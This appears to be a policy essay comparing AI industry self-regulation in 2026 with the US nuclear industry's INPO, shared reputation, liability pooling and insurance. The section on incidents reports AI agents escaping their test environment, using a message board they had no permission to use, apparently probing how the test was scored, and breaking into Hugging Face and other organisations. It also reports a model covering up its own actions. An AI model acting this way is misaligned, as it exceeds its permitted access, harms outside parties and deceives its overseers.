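Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed with the essay and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

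External evaluators are outside people or organisations that test a developer's models or check its safeguards. Most have worked from outside the company, testing a nearly finished model for a limited time and reporting what it can do. Embedded evaluators would work inside the company while it trains a model and uses it internally, and could in principle watch staff decide what to do about a bad test result.

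Having an evaluator inside the company early matters because an AI model can do damage before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. The pre-release test that Hassabis proposed would have come too late to prevent this. An evaluator inside the company would have had a better chance of noticing that the internal testing was badly contained.

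The closest nuclear parallel to embedded evaluators is the NRC's resident inspectors, who work full-time at every plant, unlike INPO teams, which leave after two weeks. But a utility cannot send the NRC's inspectors away, whereas an AI company invites its evaluators and can set the terms they work under. How much embedded evaluators achieve will depend on those terms, especially on what they may see and whom they may warn.

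ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned in the rest of its headline that putting the agreement into practice would be harder. Embedding evaluators is the easiest of Amodei's steps to put into practice because a company can do it alone, but that also means it binds only the companies that choose it.

### The White House Accord, layer by layer

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The six leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and representatives of Microsoft attended the gathering, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026),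 but neither company signed.

The Accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and then sets out four layers of controls and audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length.

**Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and after release. This monitoring covers areas that include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that this requirement follows a series of incidents at the signatories.

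A separate team inside the company checks that the controls and monitoring work and that someone fixes any problems. The Kemeny Commission recommended a similar safety group for every utility.

Under the Accord, a company works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether its controls and monitoring operate as intended. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing, so two companies could hire different firms to carry out very different checks.

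An independent **board committee** receives reports from the internal team and the outside assessor, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The Accord requires independent assessments, but the assessor need not work inside the company or stay for any minimum time. Anthropic and OpenAI could meet this requirement with the evaluators they have promised to embed, but another signatory could use an auditor who visits for a few days a year.

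The standard for the assessment is also weak. An assessor who checks whether controls work "as intended" could approve a control that does very little, as long as it does what the company designed it to do. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports a similar objection from Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, who said that companies could "define what counts as safety". INPO's inspectors, by contrast, apply the same criteria to every plant.

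The signatories may yet close this gap, because they also agreed to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg calling the Accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept. The need for broad agreement may explain why the text is so general. Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed the earlier plan for a body with government involvement, but both signed the Accord.

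The Accord also does not set out who is qualified to be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole in the deal, though her company sells AI assurance services and would benefit from an accreditation requirement. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would certify auditors, and the Accord could rely on that certification if both arrangements come into being.

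### What has happened since the signing

The government set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up. It adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its working groups deals with the Accord. A vice chair, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and similar problems. INPO also requires prompt reports, and it passes the lessons on to every other plant. It is not yet clear whether the new system will inform rival companies as well as officials.

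On 3 December, the task force met all six signatories, with Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI, and they agreed on the first dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls these official deadlines for four central goals of a nonbinding accord. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the companies until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

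Each company is to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will check, which is an odd order. The companies may have wanted the auditor's advice on the standards, which would be sensible, but an auditor who helps to write the standards is less independent when checking the controls against them. INPO keeps these roles apart in training, where a separate board decides on accreditation.

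The signatories' other steps since September differ by company. Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill that would require outside evaluation of the largest developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft that competes with several others. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each company and its models, and would have to report certain imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours. The bill is the only plan for outside evaluators that would require them to warn anyone other than the company.

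In November, Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, an international declaration, with eight other AI companies and six governments. They agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the pledge.

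Google's main public contribution is still its part in the planned standards body. Meta, Nvidia and xAI have committed to the December and January deadlines, which will be the first real test of whether all six signatories do what they agreed to.

### How the arrangements compare with INPO

INPO borrows inspectors from rival companies, but the AI arrangements all rely on a company's own employees or on outside specialists, so rivals never see how a developer works. The table compares INPO with the arrangements that several AI companies share. It leaves out safety frameworks and embedded evaluators, which each company adopts separately.

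| | INPO | 2023 commitments | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord | Planned standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Every US nuclear utility | 16 companies by 2024 | Founded by four companies; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it; other members undecided |
| **Inspectors** | INPO staff and people from other utilities | Independent experts for part of the testing | None | Internal team and an outside auditor | Certified outside auditors; its own testers under discussion |
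| **Access** | Two weeks on site in a full review, plus continuous plant data | Each company decides | Members share information | No minimum set | Tests before release; extent undecided |
| **Grading** | 1 (best) to 5 | None, apart from scores by academics | None | None | None announced |
| **Penalties** | Appeal to the utility's board; suspension as a last resort | None | None announced | None | None announced |
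| **Publicity** | Reports confidential; chief executives learn one another's grades | Companies publish their models' capabilities and limits | Publishes general advice | Reports go to the company's board committee | Rules for reporting incidents planned |
| **Funding** | Mostly members' dues | Each company pays its own costs | Member companies | Each company hires its own auditor | Not announced; Hassabis proposed mostly industry money |

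## Would one company's accident cost the whole industry public trust?

Nuclear utilities had a selfish reason to inspect one another, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The other utilities lost some public support and probably some market value because of Three Mile Island, although much of the industry's decline had other causes. AI developers had a run of serious incidents in 2026, but there is little sign so far that one developer's incident has hurt the others.

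### Why a shared reputation tempts companies to cut corners

Suppose ten companies of equal size run dangerous plants, and the public cannot tell a careful company from a careless one. An accident at any of them would cost the industry $10 billion in lost business, spread evenly among the ten companies. One company can save $20 million a year by cutting its precautions, but doing so raises the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point.

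That cut costs the industry an expected $100 million a year, which is 1 percent of $10 billion. The company that makes it saves $20 million and bears only a tenth of the expected loss, or $10 million. It therefore gains $10 million, while the ten companies together are $80 million worse off. If all ten make the same cut, the chance of an accident rises by about ten percentage points, and each company saves $20 million a year but bears an expected loss of $100 million.

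In general, let *s* be the company's saving from cutting precautions, *p* the added chance of an accident, *L* the industry's total loss from an accident and *a* the company's share of that loss. The company gains from cutting precautions when *s* is greater than *a* × *p* × *L*, and the industry as a whole loses when *s* is less than *p* × *L*. In the example, both are true for any saving between $10 million and $100 million.

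The temptation to free ride depends heavily on the number of companies. With fifty equal companies, each would bear 2 percent of the loss, and a saving of just over $2 million would be enough to tempt one of them. With five, the company in the example would only break even. Frontier AI has far fewer developers than nuclear power had utilities, so it should suffer less from free riding. A company that has an accident also usually loses more than its rivals because it has to pay for a wrecked plant, which further weakens the temptation.

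*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes an industry's reputation as a public good, because customers can judge a whole industry more easily than the quality of one firm. A shared reputation, on its own, therefore makes companies less careful. If the public blamed only the careless company, that company would bear the full $100 million and would keep its precautions in place. But a shared reputation also gives each company a reason to watch the others.

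A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to keep one another's secrets. After the accident, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging facts about the operator's practices and the manufacturer's quality control began to come out. The two sides abruptly settled out of court. According to Trout, other plant owners had pressed them to settle to spare the industry more bad publicity.

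### How far public support fell

Bhardwaj writes in Live Science that public support for nuclear power fell from a record 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979. Both figures come from polls by The New York Times and CBS News, according to a Times article that Ganzer (2011) reposted on a blog. The pollsters asked whether respondents approved of building more nuclear plants. Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues, who are CBS pollsters, confirm the 69 percent in *Poll* but give no figure for 1979.

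The two polls were two years apart, so the 23-point drop includes any change of opinion before March 1979. The Harris organisation's polls are a better guide because it asked the same question several times before and after the accident. *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a 1980 review from Resources for the Future, compares the Harris series with more than forty other polls from the nine months after the accident.

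Before the accident, supporters of new plants led opponents by 26 points in the Harris polls. Shortly afterwards, they led by one point. The lead recovered to 19 points by August, then disappeared twice in October and November, around the time the Kemeny Commission published its report. By January 1980 it had recovered to 12 points, a little under half its level before the accident.

Opinion had also begun to turn against nuclear power before the accident at Three Mile Island. In October 1978, a Harris poll found for the first time that a clear majority opposed a nuclear plant in their own community, by 56 percent to 35. When CBS and the Times repeated the question shortly after the accident, the answers had hardly changed. Views on safety barely changed either. In the week after the accident, 67 percent called nuclear plants very safe or somewhat safe, compared with 64 percent six months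 earlier.

These numbers suggest a smaller fall than the popular account does, but they also contain the best evidence that the utilities shared a reputation. In three early national polls, between 50 and 75 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, rejected the idea that the accident was a freak event. Consistent majorities also accused Metropolitan Edison of hiding the danger, so people could blame the company and still draw conclusions about other companies' reactors.

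When the utilities formally founded INPO in December 1979, they did not know how public opinion of nuclear power would develop. Harris had just recorded two polls in which opponents outnumbered supporters. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* quoted an unnamed industry official as saying "we're fighting for our lives".

### What investors made of it

Share prices are another test. If investors thought the Three Mile Island accident had hurt only the plant's owner, other nuclear utilities' shares should not have fallen because of it. Researchers usually look for abnormal returns, the part of a share's gain or loss that movements in the whole market do not explain.

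*The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy* (Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer, 2012) describes two 1983 studies that found losses in nuclear utilities' shares after the Three Mile Island accident. Bowen, Castanias and Daley used daily prices and found that shares of utilities with a large commitment to nuclear power fell further than those of other utilities. Hill and Schneeweis used monthly prices and found significant losses for nuclear utilities in the month of the accident and the month after, but none for other utilities. The Energy Information Administration's *Investor perceptions of nuclear power* estimated that $100 invested in an average nuclear utility the day before the accident lost 10 percent relative to the same sum in an average utility without reactors.

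Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983) disagreed in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*. They followed 17 utilities that ran their own reactors and 28 that had none, from 60 weeks before the accident to 60 weeks after. Only the shares of General Public Utilities, which owned Three Mile Island, drifted steadily downwards. A later journal version, *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, disagrees with Bowen and his colleagues by name.

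Their more advanced test, however, was too weak to settle the matter. It measured the change in the average weekly return over the whole period after the accident. A single fall of 10 percent, averaged over 60 weeks, is about 0.17 percent a week. The nuclear utilities' returns typically varied by about 2 percent from week to week, so the average had a margin of error of roughly 0.27 percent. The test would very probably have missed a loss of the size the government researchers estimated. It did not even detect a significant loss at General Public Utilities, which had told its shareholders in May 1979 that it faced bankruptcy without government help.

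They also found that shares in all utilities became much more volatile after the accident, and that utilities without reactors were affected almost as much as those with them. Fear of nuclear accidents is unlikely to explain this, so investors must have had other worries about the electricity business.

Investors also distinguished between nuclear utilities. Aktar (2005) notes in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* that utilities with more nuclear capacity had lost more after the accident. Ferstl and colleagues report that Aktar also found larger losses where plants stood near dense populations. The utilities thus shared part of the damage, but those with more exposure lost more.

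### Troubles that began before the accident

Many American reactor cancellations had nothing to do with the accident at Three Mile Island. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 percent of the cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. Orders had also collapsed by then. According to Time, utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979.

*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, a blog post by Koomey and Hultman, explains why utilities did not need most of the plants they were building. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, and utilities planned their reactors expecting that growth to continue. After the oil shocks, it fell to around 3 percent. Utilities normally keep spare capacity equal to 15 to 20 percent of peak demand, but from 1975 to 1984 they had between 30 and 41 percent.

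Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980, which is ruinous for a project that takes a decade to build and earns nothing until it is finished. Builders had also started many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete, and costs rose during construction. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays, though they had no comparable accident.

*How we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* takes the opposite view, that the accident itself halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. That is hard to reconcile with the record of reactor orders. The accident might still have prevented a recovery later in the 1980s, when interest rates came down, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Koomey accepts that the new safety rules raised costs and delayed plants already under construction, and that the accident did lasting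 harm to the industry's credibility.

The harm was therefore real, but the industry was already in trouble. That may have made the utilities more willing to cooperate, since companies with costly half-built reactors and falling demand were less able to withstand a loss of public support.

### Accidents abroad

Chernobyl is a cleaner test of shared reputation than Three Mile Island, because no American company was involved. The reactor that exploded in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 was a type that American utilities did not use. Even so, for the first time a majority of Americans, 62 percent, opposed new plants, and HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* describes the shift as long-lasting. In the CBS series, approval was 34 percent that year. American utilities' shares fell over the 20 days after the accident, and utilities with reactors lost more, according to a study that Ferstl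 and colleagues cite.

INPO was in its seventh year when the Chernobyl accident happened. It could not inspect Soviet reactors, so even perfect discipline among US utilities could not fully protect their reputation. This helps explain why the industry later created the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2011, when a tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Public approval of new plants in the United States, which had recovered to 57 percent by 2008, dropped to 43 percent. Dutton and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of Americans still thought their own country's plants were generally safe. When Langer Research Associates (2011) asked whether the crisis had made people less confident in nuclear power, 42 percent said yes and 51 percent said it had made no difference.

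Ferstl and colleagues found significant abnormal losses for nuclear utilities in Japan, France and Germany in the week after the Fukushima disaster, but could not confirm any in the United States. Three days after the tsunami, the German government announced that it would thoroughly reconsider its nuclear policy, and it later closed every reactor in the country. In *The financial impact of the Fukushima reactor meltdown on the stock returns*, a thesis on three German nuclear companies, Schug puts their shareholders' loss at €6.94 billion and attributes part of it to Chancellor Merkel's announcement.

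German utilities did nothing to cause the Fukushima accident, and their reactors were no more dangerous in March 2011 than they had been in February. They lost far more than American utilities because their government acted on the public's fear. This suggests that a shared reputation does the most damage when politicians act on public distrust.

Trust can also return. Bisconti Research (2026) reports that 77 percent of Americans now favour nuclear energy.

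### When AI agents broke into other companies

The most serious AI incident of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, could hack computer systems. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The platform disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

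In August, METR published a *Brief independent investigation* of the attack. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be unable to contact one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they had no permission to use. Around 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

At the end of July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Bhardwaj also mentions an AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia. Sanger (2026) reported at the end of September that the companies had discovered almost all of these incidents after the fact, and that OpenAI had just stopped work on a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had covered up its own actions.

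So far these incidents resemble the warnings that came before Three Mile Island more than the accident itself. Bhardwaj thinks one will eventually cause large-scale harm, such as shutting down an electricity grid or a city's water supply.

### Have other developers paid a price?

The damage to rivals is hard to measure because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins within two weeks of each other. If customers lost faith in Anthropic, the cause could have been its own conduct or OpenAI's. The clearest evidence would come from a developer that had no incident that summer. Share prices help little, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic traded on a stock exchange at the time, and Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising.

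Another problem with opinion polls is that Americans were wary of AI long before July. Trout cites an April 2025 Pew Research Center survey as evidence of general pessimism. Victor wrote in the Los Angeles Times in September that public fears were rising, but gave no figures. As with nuclear power in 1978, a trend that began before the accident can easily be mistaken for its result.

The commercial news, however, does not suggest that customers left OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face, let alone that they left its rivals. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cited unnamed sources for the company's revenue rate in late September. An August report had put the figure at just over $40 billion. Both figures were leaked, and they may not be comparable. According to Sanger, many on Wall Street expected Anthropic's coming share sale to value the company at more than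 $2 trillion.

Insurance could give an early signal of whether AI developers share the risk to their reputation. Trout explains that insurers such as Chubb and Munich Re had begun to cover AI products by 2025, though only for small and medium losses. If these insurers raised prices for all developers or stopped covering them because of one developer's incident, that would be good evidence that the risk was shared.

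A loss of public trust in the AI industry would most likely show up as opposition to data centres. Sanger describes them as suddenly one of the most contentious issues of the 2026 midterm elections, and points out that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build one than to release a new model. But residents may oppose a data centre because of its noise or electricity use, regardless of their views on rogue agents. Attributing opposition to the summer's incidents would require evidence that it grew after July in places where these other complaints had not changed.

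### Trout's case for an "AI Three Mile Island"

Trout argues that a rare and catastrophic accident would hurt every frontier developer and could bring on a new "AI winter", a long period of little investment or interest. Since no such accident has happened, the argument relies on analogy. Demand for flights has fallen after fatal crashes, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima each produced a backlash against the whole nuclear industry.

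The case that AI developers share a reputation is strongest for catastrophes, because customers have no experience of their own to judge by. Trout does not claim that developers share a reputation in everything. Ordinary users can see fairly well how reliable a chatbot is, and reviewers compare products in detail, so a developer with a poor product mostly harms itself. Business customers have a harder time judging what an AI system will do once they depend on it.

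Companies might also need to check one another because of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, even if all of them mean well. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them releases it is about 40 percent. Requiring developers to show one another their evidence before release would catch some of these mistakes.

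The analogy with nuclear power is weak here because AI customers can switch suppliers, while electricity customers could not choose whose reactor supplied them. After an accident at one AI developer, a worried business could move its work to a rival with a better record. Ferstl and colleagues found a similar pattern after Fukushima, when shares in alternative energy companies rose as nuclear shares fell. Those gains went to another industry, but an accident at an AI developer may benefit its direct competitors, which would then have less reason to help prevent it.

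That would change if people came to see the danger in AI itself rather than in one company's carelessness. In 1979, most Americans did not treat Three Mile Island as a freak event. They might respond the same way to an AI accident, especially since several developers have now lost control of their agents in similar ways.

Even then, people can distrust a technology without wanting to give it up. Only 15 to 20 percent of Americans in any poll after Three Mile Island wanted to close all nuclear plants for good, according to Resources for the Future. After Chernobyl, 47 percent of those who opposed new plants still wanted the existing ones to keep running. The utilities kept selling electricity from their reactors throughout, but distrust hurt them when they needed permission to build new ones.

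AI developers may well be in the same position. People who fear AI can keep using it at work, and revenue can rise while trust falls. Rising revenue is evidence that customers will not leave, but it is weak evidence of whether voters will refuse data centres or demand strict laws. Executives and commentators describe the developers' shared reputation as a danger, but nobody has yet measured a loss from it.

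### Does a disaster have to come first?

Victor thinks that probably no AI incident so far has been enough to inspire a serious system of self-regulation. Events since July are consistent with his view. The developers have promised evaluators, auditors and a standards body, but none has agreed to let its rivals inspect and grade it.

The nuclear industry also ignored smaller warnings. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the industry's credibility in 1975, and a valve stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, but the utilities founded INPO only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

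Three Mile Island shows that an industry can lose public trust after an accident that kills no one. The accident frightened the public, and in one national poll soon afterwards, 12 percent of Americans were extremely worried about their own or their family's safety. It also nearly ruined a company, and by 1983 the estimated cost of the cleanup had reached $975 million. An attack on a platform used mainly by software developers is much less likely to frighten the public or bring a company close to ruin.

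Waiting for something worse before organising would be risky. German utilities never got the chance to win back public trust after Fukushima, because the government had decided to close their reactors. Trout warns that public pressure after a disaster may likewise force governments to hold back the AI industry, and sees no reason why developers cannot organise before one. Victor adds that delay will make organising harder, since more companies, in China and elsewhere, will learn to build frontier models and would have to join.

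Bhardwaj is more hopeful, and takes the executives' proposals as evidence that they see the risk as collective. Elon Musk, for example, has suggested that companies review one another's advanced models before release. But recognising a common danger does not remove the temptation to free ride. In the ten-company example, all ten would be better off under a rule against cutting precautions, but each would still gain $10 million a year by breaking it unnoticed.

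## Can companies be made to pay for each other's accidents?

Reactor owners in the United States must help pay for one another's accidents. Congress added this duty to the law in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, and a serious accident could now cost every owner about $158 million per reactor. AI developers have no such duty, but a legislature could create one, and detailed proposals exist. The nuclear record only partly supports these proposals, because shared liability probably did not lead the utilities to found INPO, and it makes companies less careful unless somebody checks on them.

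### How the Price-Anderson Act divides the bill

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance and insurers did not offer it. The Act caps what reactor owners owe the public after an accident and sets out who pays up to that cap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025.

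Each site must carry $500 million of liability insurance, which covers injuries, property damage and the living costs of people who have to leave their homes. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that ordinary insurance companies formed to share the risk. The average site paid about $1.5 million for this insurance in 2025, or 0.3 percent of the sum insured.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, every owner of a large reactor in the country owes a retrospective premium. The premium is an equal share of the excess for each reactor, up to about $158 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). With 95 reactors in the pool, these premiums can add about $15 billion in coverage.

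No one sets this money aside in advance. The American Nuclear Society notes that owners would pay in annual instalments. *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes older limits under which an owner owed up to $95.8 million per plant but no more than $10 million in any year, so full payment could take about ten years. The pool therefore depends on the owners still being solvent years after the accident. The plants GAO examined belong to limited liability companies, whose parent companies are not automatically liable for their debts.

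If a court finds that claims may exceed both sources of money, each owner owes up to 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor. That brings the total to just over $16 billion. The owners owe the public nothing beyond this, and Congress has committed only to consider whether more relief is necessary.

### A $5 billion accident

Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage to the public. American Nuclear Insurers pays the first $500 million, and the companies that own the country's 95 reactors pay the other $4.5 billion, or about $47.4 million per reactor. A company with twenty reactors pays about $947 million. The company that caused the accident pays the same amount per reactor as the others.

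If an accident causes damage *D*, the site has insurance *P* and the pool has *N* reactors, the owner of *k* reactors pays *k* × (*D* − *P*) / *N*, until the charge reaches the limit per reactor. With today's figures, it reaches that limit at about $15.5 billion of damage. Including the 5 percent surcharge, the most a company could owe for one accident is about $166 million if it has one reactor and $3.3 billion if it has twenty.

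These sums give owners a reason to watch one another. If better maintenance at one plant cost $1 million a year and lowered the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident there by a tenth of a percentage point, it would prevent an expected $5 million of damage a year, of which $4.5 million would otherwise come from the pool. A rival with twenty reactors elsewhere would save about $947,000 a year. All the other owners together would save almost $4.5 million, so it would be in their interest to insist on the maintenance.

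But if the plant's own company has no other reactors, it would save just $47,000 a year in expected premiums, so it would not spend $1 million for that reason alone. Economists call this moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears part of the loss.

Without the pool, the company would have a stronger incentive to do the maintenance, but still too weak an incentive. If it has assets of $1 billion, it is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the $4.5 billion in damages it would owe. It stands to lose $1 billion at most, so the maintenance would save it an expected $1 million a year. Its victims would receive $1.5 billion, including the insurance, instead of the full $5 billion. The pool compensates victims much better, but it cuts the company's own stake in preventing the accident to about a twentieth.

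Pooling therefore makes reactors safer only if the other owners' vigilance makes up for that loss. But each owner can free ride on the others' vigilance. Another owner of a single reactor would also save $47,000 a year from the better maintenance, hardly enough to pay an engineer to inspect the reactor. So the owners need a joint inspectorate that they all fund, such as INPO.

Real owners have more reason to be careful than this arithmetic suggests, because an accident also ruins their reactor and leaves them with a costly cleanup. The utilities share those losses too, but not through retrospective premiums.

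### The insurer the utilities own

After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worried that an owner might be unable to pay to clean up its own site. It now requires each site to have at least $1.06 billion of insurance to cover stabilising and decontaminating the reactor. According to the NRC, only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) provides this insurance.

NEIL is a mutual insurer, so the utilities it insures also own it and bear its losses. If one of them neglects a plant and the plant fails, the others help pay for the damage. NEIL relies on INPO to protect itself. A utility must belong to INPO to join NEIL (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). INPO's inspections also influence which risks NEIL accepts and what premium it charges, according to Trout's 2025 article on insurance and frontier AI.

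A utility needs the insurance to satisfy the NRC, only NEIL sells it, and NEIL requires INPO membership. A utility suspended from INPO could therefore lose its insurance and breach a federal rule. AI developers' arrangements have no comparable sanction.

An ordinary premium also gives managers a more immediate reason to run a plant well, because NEIL can charge more next year for a badly run one. A retrospective premium falls due only after a disaster, which the managers may expect never to see.

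American Nuclear Insurers also inspects plants, using nuclear engineers on its permanent staff, and adjusts each site's premium based on what they find. Trout reports that these adjustments correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that INPO usually keeps private. But American Nuclear Insurers was already insuring Three Mile Island when the 1979 accident happened. Trout grants that sceptics have a point, and suggests that mutuals are better than investor-owned insurers at making companies cooperate. One accident is weak evidence for that, particularly since NEIL has always operated alongside INPO and a stricter NRC.

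### Did shared liability create INPO?

The timing counts against shared liability as the main cause of the industry's self-regulation. Utilities had been liable for one another's accidents since 1975, but they founded INPO only in 1979, and the liability rules had not changed in between. Trout also notes in a footnote that the operators formed no effective body to police themselves until they had lived through a major accident and begun to pay for such accidents in advance through insurance.

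The sums were also small. The usual figure for 1979 is a maximum of $5 million per reactor, or roughly $20 million in today's money. A utility with three reactors would have owed at most $15 million for a disaster at another company's plant. By comparison, if the disputed government estimate of a 10 percent relative loss in nuclear utilities' shares is right, a utility worth $1 billion lost $100 million because of another company's reactor.

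Three Mile Island never triggered the retrospective premiums, so the other utilities paid nothing through the federal pool. Private insurers had $140 million available for claims from the public, and by the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003 they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

NEIL cannot explain why INPO was founded either, because the utilities set up NEIL after the accident, in 1980 by the usual account. NEIL's membership rule could strengthen INPO only once INPO existed.

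Shared liability may get some of its credit from an ambiguous phrase. Trout's 2024 paper comes close to listing all four conditions for INPO's success. Besides mutual insurance, it names peer pressure, a perennial threat of regulation and "shared liability in the form of fragile public trust". "Liability" here refers figuratively to the utilities' shared reputation. A reader who takes it to mean legal liability will credit the Price-Anderson Act with something the paper attributes to public opinion.

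Shared costs more plausibly helped INPO last. The largest possible retrospective premium is now more than thirty times the usual 1979 figure, without adjusting for inflation, and NEIL has made INPO membership a condition of insurance. Even the link between insurance and INPO membership may still have been weak in 1992, when the National Research Council's committee called for using the threat of cancelled insurance.

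### What an AI developer owes after a catastrophe

American law can make an AI developer pay for its own accidents, but not for a rival's. Its liability depends mostly on tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan expects this to remain so until the government regulates AI development more strictly.

Victims usually have to prove negligence, which means showing that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts judge care by what is reasonable practice. This standard is awkward in a young industry, because if every developer leaves out a costly precaution, each can argue that leaving it out was normal.

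A developer that loses in court owes all the damage, because its liability has no cap like the one in the Price-Anderson Act. In practice, it pays until its insurance and assets run out. Lawfare published an argument that the prospect of such judgments or expensive settlements can push developers towards safer practices even while Congress fails to agree on regulation.

Courts have had little chance to show how they would treat a catastrophe caused by AI. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI in August. They allege that ChatGPT contributed to wrongful death, mental distress and a "dangerous public nuisance". Rulings on these claims may clarify how careful a developer must be with its users, but they would leave much of the law on large disasters unsettled.

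Some lawyers would replace negligence with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make frontier AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Ramakrishnan defends the negligence standard, with qualifications.

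Either rule would give a developer a reason to improve its own safety, but not a financial reason to inspect a rival, because the developer would still owe nothing if the rival had an accident.

### What insurers cover

Developers already carry liability insurance, including policies for faulty technology services, injury and property damage, and sometimes cyberattacks. Trout found at the end of 2025 that very few of these policies mentioned AI. Brokers expected them to cover most of the losses AI had caused so far, such as those from false answers and copyright violations, and courts tend to read an unclear policy in the customer's favour. But insurers had begun to write AI exclusions as losses mounted, and the insurance data company Verisk was about to introduce generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies.

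Catastrophes are almost entirely uninsured. Standard policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any single claim. If an AI agent shut down an electricity grid, the developer's insurers would probably pay little or nothing.

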